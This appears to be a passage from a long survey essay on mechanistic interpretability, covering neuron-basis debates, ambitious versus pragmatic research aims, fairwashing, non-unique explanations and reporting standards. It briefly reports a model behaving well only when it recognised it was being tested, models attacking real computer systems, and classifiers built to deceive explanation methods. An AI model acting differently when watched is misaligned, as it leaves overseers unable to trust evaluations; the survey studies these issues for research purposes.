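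Neurons are an obvious candidate for the unit of explanation, because the network applies its nonlinear operation to each one separately. But many neurons each respond to things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron serves several unrelated concepts. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

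In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's ability to make a verb agree with its subject.

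Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment from circuit tracing and found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Their circuits need no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the original network. But the agreement test used sentences built from simple templates. It switched off neurons but not attention heads, so the 200-neuron circuit leaves out whatever the heads contributed.

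*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

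Better tools and newer models account for some of this difference, but the figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its job is narrower if we ignore the weak responses. Another neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots. Someone who saw only the neuron after training and sorted its texts by meaning might count two unrelated jobs. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices but thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

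The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the non-activating passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than passages that nearly match the description.

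*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest only 21.5%. But the number of neurons kept grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is cleaner by percentage, but a full account of one token would be twenty times as long.

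In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

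A label such as "adds John" leaves out how the network recognised either subject. The method Shone and Dunlap used to read a neuron's contribution, the J-lens, may also leave something out, because it picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), those concepts are a small part of a model's activity, and much more automatic processing lies beneath them. A neuron that mainly serves this processing might look unimportant or incoherent through the J-lens.

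Even if every neuron were easy to label, the residual stream would still need explaining. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack extra features into the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not into the neurons. If so, studying the neurons would show what each MLP block did but not how the network stores the results between blocks. An autoencoder on the residual stream can gather a scattered concept under one label, but it adds an error vector. Describing the network by its neurons adds no such error, but it may split one concept or fact among many entries in a very long list.

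### Understanding the network or solving a problem

Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much understanding they need. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for trying to understand networks completely. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which shows a programmer the state of a program as it runs. Without one, the programmer has to print a few values at a time and guess the rest, and may miss a mistaken assumption.

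Gao also argues that engineers who make a model safer by trial and error, without knowing why their method works, can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding the mechanism would give them a better chance of predicting the failure, even in future models quite unlike today's.

Leo Gao suggests measuring progress towards this distant goal by replacing activations with predictions from written explanations, or by applying causal scrubbing, and checking whether the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and gradually make them harder. The indirect object circuit had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, although Gao concedes that a model trained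 to be readable is not directly comparable with an ordinary one.

One reader of the post replied that complete understanding is unattainable because an AI system inherits too much of the world's detail for a person to hold in mind. The reader argued that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of a single answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the system that might overturn it. The reader agreed that researchers could aim for answers that are well supported without being certain, but saw little reason to call that goal ambitious. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt.

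Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues make the opposing case in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

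The Google DeepMind team wants to judge research by "proxy tasks", concrete problems whose solution would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and lowered their reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Autoencoders were, however, good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

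This argument depends on the team's stated aims, which are for advanced AI to go well and for their work to produce results within about ten years. Someone who wanted a scientific theory of neural networks could accept all their evidence and still choose reverse engineering, which the team describes as one bet among several.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that once improvement on a task becomes the only visible progress, researchers may stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. But a proxy task can test understanding. The Google DeepMind team recommends one in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it.

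The best tool also depends on the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice for someone who needs only a detector, but it doesn't explain the model's mechanisms. Researchers who insist on complete mechanisms have so far had to exclude the large models that people use.

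Anthropic's interpretability team, for years the best-known advocate of complete explanation, has also changed course. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems, so the team increasingly has to investigate particular incidents. The team has reason to want a different kind of explanation soon, but none of this is evidence that a complete explanation is impossible.

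### Which cases get explained

Researchers also choose which examples to study and publish, and one memorable case can influence a field. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and says it was the only such circuit they showed and "the only one I ever saw".

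Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warned that their published circuit traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku were a biased sample, because they had chosen prompts on which their method worked. They also concentrated on the interesting features. When the model adds 36 and 59, "boring" features account for much of the computation, but the case study focuses on the few that help select 95. This is reasonable for explaining why the model answered 95 rather than 94, but would be a serious omission in explaining why it answered with a number at all.

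The researchers also defended working from the bottom up, tracing whatever features are active instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Researchers who test only their own hypotheses will miss mechanisms they never imagined. The team had expected Haiku to write rhyming verse one word at a time, but found that it considered possible rhymes before starting the line. Working from the bottom up reduces one source of bias, but the researchers still chose the prompts, grouped the features and decided what to draw.

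Leo Gao reports that randomly selected neurons and connections in OpenAI's sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of neurons and connections. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the recent work on neurons but points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description might fit ordinary text well but fail in those situations.

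### Explainers with a stake in the result

A company defending its own model might have a reason to want a false explanation, though none of these researchers has an obvious one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. Their program searches for short lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer than the model is. On income and reoffending data, it found rules that matched the model's decisions well and were considerably less unfair.

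The four-input network shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the sixteen cases is a person applying for a loan, and the first input records whether that person belongs to a certain group. The network approves three of the eight people in the group and one of the eight outside it.

| | Decisions matched | Approved in the group | Approved outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 16 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
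| "Yes when the first two inputs are on" | 14 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| "Yes when the first two are on and the last two off, or the reverse" | 14 of 16 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The two rules are equally accurate. A lender accused of favouring the group could publish the longer rule, which treats the group and everyone else alike, and a critic could publish the shorter one, which exaggerates the difference. Both could truthfully report how often their rule matches the network.

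In *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring the range of unfairness among all explanations that reach a given accuracy. Among rules that match at least 14 of the 16 decisions, the gap in approval rates ranges from zero to one half, and the two rules in the table are at opposite ends of that range. The researchers also found that a misleading explanation could still work for people whose decisions had not been used to construct it, which makes the deception harder to catch.

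*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) suggested checking an explanation's accuracy separately for each group. The longer rule is right about everyone outside the group but wrong about two of the eight people in it, both of whom the network approved. The shorter rule makes one mistake in each group, so it passes this check even though it misstates the gap as badly as the longer rule does.

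A dishonest developer can also design a model to mislead a particular explanation method. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain a decision by altering the input and observing how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased outputs when they detected these artificial inputs. Methods that look inside a network can also be fooled. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added circuits to image models so that a standard technique for picturing what a neuron responds to produced arbitrary patterns.

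*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concludes that post-hoc explanation methods can't meet the law's aims for transparency when the two sides have opposing interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant demanding an explanation usually do. Different methods, and different settings of the same method, can give different reasons for one decision, and often nothing establishes which is correct. The lender can then pick whichever reason suits it. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could also test the model directly, and might not need the explanation.

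### Can an explanation be neutral?

One response is that interpreters should keep their interests out of their science. Max Weber defended the value-free ideal, according to which scientists should minimise the influence of moral, political and personal values on how they gather and assess evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this ideal is unattainable in interpretability and probably undesirable. They point out that researchers choose their methods and topics according to what they hope to achieve. Many defenders of the ideal would accept that, because they object to values in judging evidence, not in choosing what to study. Scientists can also minimise the influence of values without removing it.

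Ayonrinde and Jaburi's other point, that values affect how much evidence researchers demand, is harder to answer. Richard Rudner made the classic version of this argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose accepting a correct explanation of a model brings a benefit of 1, and accepting a wrong one does harm of 9. Accepting an explanation is then worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the harm is 99, the threshold rises to 99%, although the evidence is the same.

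Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let other people decide what to do. That would keep the scientist's values out of the decision, but interpretability researchers can rarely give a probability that their explanation is correct. They publish a circuit and some scores, and have to judge when to stop looking for missing parts.

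Other philosophers doubt that removing the observer's point of view would make knowledge more objective. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". She argued that all knowledge comes from some position, and that people can be held responsible for their claims only if they acknowledge their own position. By this standard, an interpreter who presents autoencoder features as simply what the network contains is hiding a position. Haraway was equally critical of relativism, because treating every position as equally good also avoids responsibility for any of them.

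Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity has a social basis. Evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people who share an assumption may not notice it, so they need critics who don't share it. She thinks a community is more objective when it has public forums for criticism, shared standards for judging it, and members who change their views in response. She also thinks intellectual authority should not depend on wealth or political power.

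Some explanations are still better than others. Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may not replace evidence. A lender's wish to look fair might explain why it published the longer rule in the table, but the rule is still wrong about the two approved applicants it would reject. Someone who wants to detect discrimination can say exactly why the rule is a bad explanation for that purpose, and the lender can check that criticism against the same sixteen cases.

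The dispute over neurons has some of the features Longino recommends. Tigges and colleagues published their methods, and inneratom-ai tested the central measurement on other models within three weeks and invited the original team to find mistakes. Such criticism depends on access to the models, though. The models in that exchange have public weights, but testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

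## Once the question is fixed, is there one right explanation?

People who want different things from an explanation may reasonably end up with different ones. But even if they agree on what to explain, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors, they might find several explanations that fit equally well and contradict one another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a precise way to describe this problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would succeed by chance.

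### Questions, candidates and errors

The paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network in the network's place. Three choices define the task:

- The distribution of questions, μ (mu), sets how often each question comes up. A question can be about what the network normally does or about what it would do if someone changed an activation.
- The class of admissible explanations, *E*, might contain circuits, linear probes or short rules.
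- The error measure, *D*, is the distance between an explanation's answer and the network's.

The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error:

risk of *e* = average, over questions *q* drawn from μ, of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The best explanation in *E* is the one with the lowest risk, and its risk is the residual risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation reaches this minimum, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

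For the four-input network from the first section, suppose μ makes all sixteen cases equally likely, *D* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and *E* contains only rules that list which inputs must be on for a yes. The best rule is "yes when the first two inputs are on", which is wrong on two cases. Every other rule is wrong on at least four. The task is therefore identifiable, with a residual risk of 2/16, or 1/8.

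Now suppose the rules may also list inputs that must be off. The rule "yes when the first two are on and the third is off" is also wrong on two cases, and so is the same rule with "fourth" in place of "third". The residual risk is still 1/8, but three rules now achieve it, and they give different answers for 1101, 1110 and 1111.

High residual risk and a lack of identifiability are separate failures. If the residual risk is high, no admissible explanation fits well, so researchers need to allow other kinds. Without identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so a low error is no reason to prefer one of them.

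Familiar measures fit this scheme:

| Measure | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output with everything outside the circuit ablated? | Subsets of the network's parts | Distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's |

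None of the questions in the first row is about whether the network uses the information that the probe reads, so a researcher who reports high probe accuracy as evidence of use is claiming something the probe didn't measure.

Asking fewer questions can't narrow the choice of explanation if at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, because any such explanation is also perfect on a shorter list, and others may now be perfect too. If no explanation is perfect, dropping questions can break a tie, but for a bad reason. Without the case 1111, "yes when the first two inputs are on" makes only one mistake and beats the two longer rules, because we removed a case that it got wrong and they got right.

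### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an even smaller network, with a single input that is either 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron alone would be enough to make the output 1, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

There are four possible circuits. The table compares them with the network, setting any neuron outside the circuit to 0:

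| | Input 1 | Input 0, but A set to 1 | Input 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we ask only about the network's normal output, the circuit with only neuron A, the circuit with only neuron B, and the circuit with both all answer perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. The two neurons play identical roles in the network, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. If we also ask what happens when someone sets A or B to 1, only the circuit with both neurons answers every question correctly.

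Overdetermination is therefore a reason to ask more questions, especially about interventions. But in a large network, redundant routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

Ties can also come from underspecification, where many explanations fit the data and the method's criteria are too weak to select one, as with the three tied rules for the four-input network. Probes and sparse autoencoders are especially prone to this because they only have to predict a label or reconstruct an activation. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The tie between the three rules disappears, for example, if rules may list only inputs that must be on.

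### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such ties are by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. An interpretation was valid if each gate's value followed correctly from the gates that fed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

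They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on but not both. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". To test whether certain neurons hold one of an algorithm's intermediate values, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, give those neurons the activations they have on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of these tests that come out as predicted. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both reached 100%. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways, not counting any that only narrowed another.

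Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only in parts that aren't needed. All 85 can also be enough to compute XOR, and they conflict only if someone presents one of them as *the* way the network does it. The interpretations are harder to reconcile because they assign different logic gates to the same neurons.

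Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal way to fit an algorithm. The counts of circuits and interpretations are too low because the search skipped the larger circuits.

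Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A network with little spare capacity may therefore have fewer valid explanations, which gives some reason to hope that large models are less ambiguous than these small networks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how many explanations of one would pass the same tests.

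### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method explains such a network just as well as a trained one, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a randomised version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would probably not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. In a larger test, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly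 better than those on the randomised copies.

The probes on random networks detected real information. The numbers that represent a word at the input already carry a good deal of information about its part of speech, and much of it remains after random layers transform them. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects both what the network has learned to compute and what was already in the input.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of those models with random weights. They scored each feature by how well a language model's label for it predicted its activity. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained versions, but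 in the largest models the scores overlapped.

The features still differed. Those from random models tended to be active on only one or a few words, which makes them easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The labels may be accurate in both cases, but a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

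Interchange interventions are a stricter test, since they change the network instead of only observing it. But the test depends on an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly on any network that does the task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that:

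- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input
- each layer has some activations that lead to every possible output
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Under the first assumption, the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. Under the second, it can select activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map can then perform all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

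In practice, a flexible enough map can match an algorithm even to a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia models with random weights. Their map, a small neural network, reached 100% interchange accuracy. But it failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data, so it had apparently memorised much of what it needed. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose a map like this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will.

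The theorem does not apply if the map must be linear. With a linear map, interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed. But researchers who require a linear map are assuming that the network stores information linearly, which is one of the things they want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they can't formally justify the preference.

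### A route that opens only during the test

Even a linear intervention can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

| Unit | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | *x* | 1 |

Unit 1 changes with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 carries the signal.

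Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the activity along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally with the activity from a run on 5. The average of the two units is 0.5 on the first input and 2.5 on the second, so the intervention adds 2 to each. The three units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although unit 3 still has its old value. The difference between the inputs came from unit 1, and the intervention added it to unit 2, which is normally inactive.

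Makelov and colleagues found what they think is the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched one MLP block for a direction that records which of two names came first in a sentence. Replacing activity along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although replacing the activity of the whole block removed none. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the figure was 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and the same correction lowered it only to 127.5%.

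In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". When they applied the correction to unit 3, the obviously genuine unit in the toy network, the unit kept only 20% of its effect, so by that test it would be an illusion too.

Their calculation, however, depends on the vector's length. Removing the part that can't affect the output shortens the vector, and they use it at that shorter length, but the formula that Makelov and colleagues give is for directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, unit 3 keeps its full effect and passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, so the toy network doesn't support either side.

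Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about GPT-2. Intervening on the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both groups find the signal in the residual stream after the same layer. They disagree about what to call an effect that an intervention can produce but the model may not normally use.

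### Features made of other features

If we knew the right units of explanation, we would have fewer candidate explanations to choose from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One study compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some additions reduced the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, so it had been missing information. Others increased the error because they duplicated information it already had.

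The features in a larger dictionary aren't necessarily more basic, though. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two to represent a blue square, but one with nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one. Training rewards few active features, so it favours the combinations. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, an "Einstein" feature split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

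The second autoencoder makes the same assumptions as the first, so its parts aren't necessarily what the network uses either. But the result is evidence against the hope that simply enlarging the dictionary will lead to one final list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that individual features can change from one training run to another while the larger subspaces they occupy stay the same. There may therefore be a stable answer for subspaces even if there is none for individual features.

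### The true one, the best one or any that works

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles the algorithm out.

Realism is easiest to defend when further evidence shows that rival explanations are parts of a larger one. In the network with neurons A and B, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are both parts of a fuller explanation, which is that either neuron is enough. Realism is harder to defend for Makelov and colleagues' toy network. If we rotate the axes that describe its three hidden units, the "illusory" direction takes the role of unit 3, and the network computes exactly the same thing. Someone who thinks individual units are special can still prefer the original description,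 but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

Another response is to prefer the explanation with the most virtues, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) wrote *Evaluating Explanations* partly because two published explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, such as connecting separate observations, predicting new ones and being hard to adjust after the fact to fit contrary evidence.

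Virtues can settle some of the cases above. Simplicity favours "yes when the first two inputs are on" over its two longer rivals, and a demand for successful new predictions counts against a map that fails on unfamiliar names. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. No measure of simplicity separates A from B, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments either.

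Pragmatists accept several explanations if each does its job. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view of which task to choose, but maintains that once μ, *E* and *D* are fixed, how well an explanation performs is a matter of fact.

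This works as long as people ask only questions on which the explanations agree. "A only" and "B only" both predict the two-neuron network's output perfectly, so either is enough for someone who only wants to predict it. But if an engineer who wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1 relies on "A only" and switches off A, the network will still output 1 through B.

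## How should the omissions be recorded?

The engineer would have had a warning if a one-line note beside "A only" had read, "We checked normal outputs and never switched A off." Researchers have proposed several formats for such notes, and some researchers already publish part of the information these notes would contain.

### What authors have to declare

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a checklist for authors, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a completed copy. The checklist covers whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and whether the paper discusses its limitations. Under the guidelines for the first item, authors should state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction, and claim no more generality than their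 results support.

These two items apply to any machine learning paper, so they don't mention ablation baselines or unexplained variance. They are also easy to satisfy. In the completed copy, the justification for the first answer is "The paper contribution reflects the claims made", which only repeats the question. The justification for the second refers readers to a section of the paper.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter rule for interpretability papers that make causal claims, such as "this circuit produces the answer". Authors would have to:

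1. state in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. give a test of each core assumption, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

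Records of omissions should follow the example of econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions behind a causal claim so that others can dispute them. Lin and Liu mainly object that interpretability researchers report a score where they should state an assumption. For example, researchers can't tell from the size of an intervention's effect whether the effect came through a normally dormant pathway, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

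Their evidence is weaker than it looks. One coder checked ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger audit of thirty papers also reports no such sections, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections a paper has. Audits can also put too much weight on the format of a disclosure. The audit of ten papers lists Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object circuit as having no test that could count against its claims, but that paper tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test.

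Authors can also avoid the rule by describing their results without causal words. A pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses a test that is harder to evade this way. It compares the strength of a paper's claims with the strength of its methods, using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. A hedged claim, such as "may encode", goes on the same rung as the unhedged version, with only the confidence of the coding lowered, because adding "may" to a causal claim doesn't turn it into a claim about correlation.

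### Recording the question and the error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors declare the behaviour, the inputs, the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure. They should then report the residual risk, the uncertainty and a comparison with a null, such as a randomised network. If the evidence fits several explanations, they should report all of them instead of picking one. They should also state the scope of the claim, the assumptions behind it and the alternatives that remain. They don't have to use the paper's notation, but they should be able to state their choices.

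Authors could still choose a question that favours their explanation, but readers could see that they had. The engineer with the two-neuron network would get a warning from seeing "B only" in the list of explanations that fit equally well. Such a list is useful only if someone has looked for rival explanations, and nobody can list every rival explanation of a language model.

Barez and colleagues propose a similar protocol, partly to stop researchers from publishing only favourable examples. Researchers would define the scope, choose baselines and run the method with different random seeds and settings. They would then score it for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, and report all five results together with failures and behaviours they could not explain.

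One of their measures, behavioural coverage, can reveal an omission that the researcher doesn't know about. It is the share of inputs on which removing the identified components has a meaningful effect. In the four-input network, removing neuron A changes the answer on three of the four cases where the network answers yes. The exception, 0011, is evidence of another route to yes, even for a researcher who hasn't noticed neuron B. In a larger network, low coverage could also mean that a backup took over from the removed component.

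The two proposals differ in the resources they require. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several nulls need at most one run of the network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty from activations they already stored. Twenty random comparisons are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21. Barez and colleagues think scoring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, mainly because of the computation and human testing.

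Circuit tracing may be one of the more expensive methods to test against a randomised network. A transcoder trained on the original network would probably do badly on the randomised one simply because the activations were unfamiliar, so doing better on the original would prove little. A fairer comparison would need a second transcoder trained on the randomised network, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the cost of training one as significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them, and attribution graphs often begin as exploratory work.

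### What a finding leaves open

Hu and colleagues focus on the steps from a finding to a claim about a mechanism. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers learned to separate questions that they had once treated as one:

| Finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a property from the activations | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
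| Changing a component changes the output | The component matters | What operation it performs |
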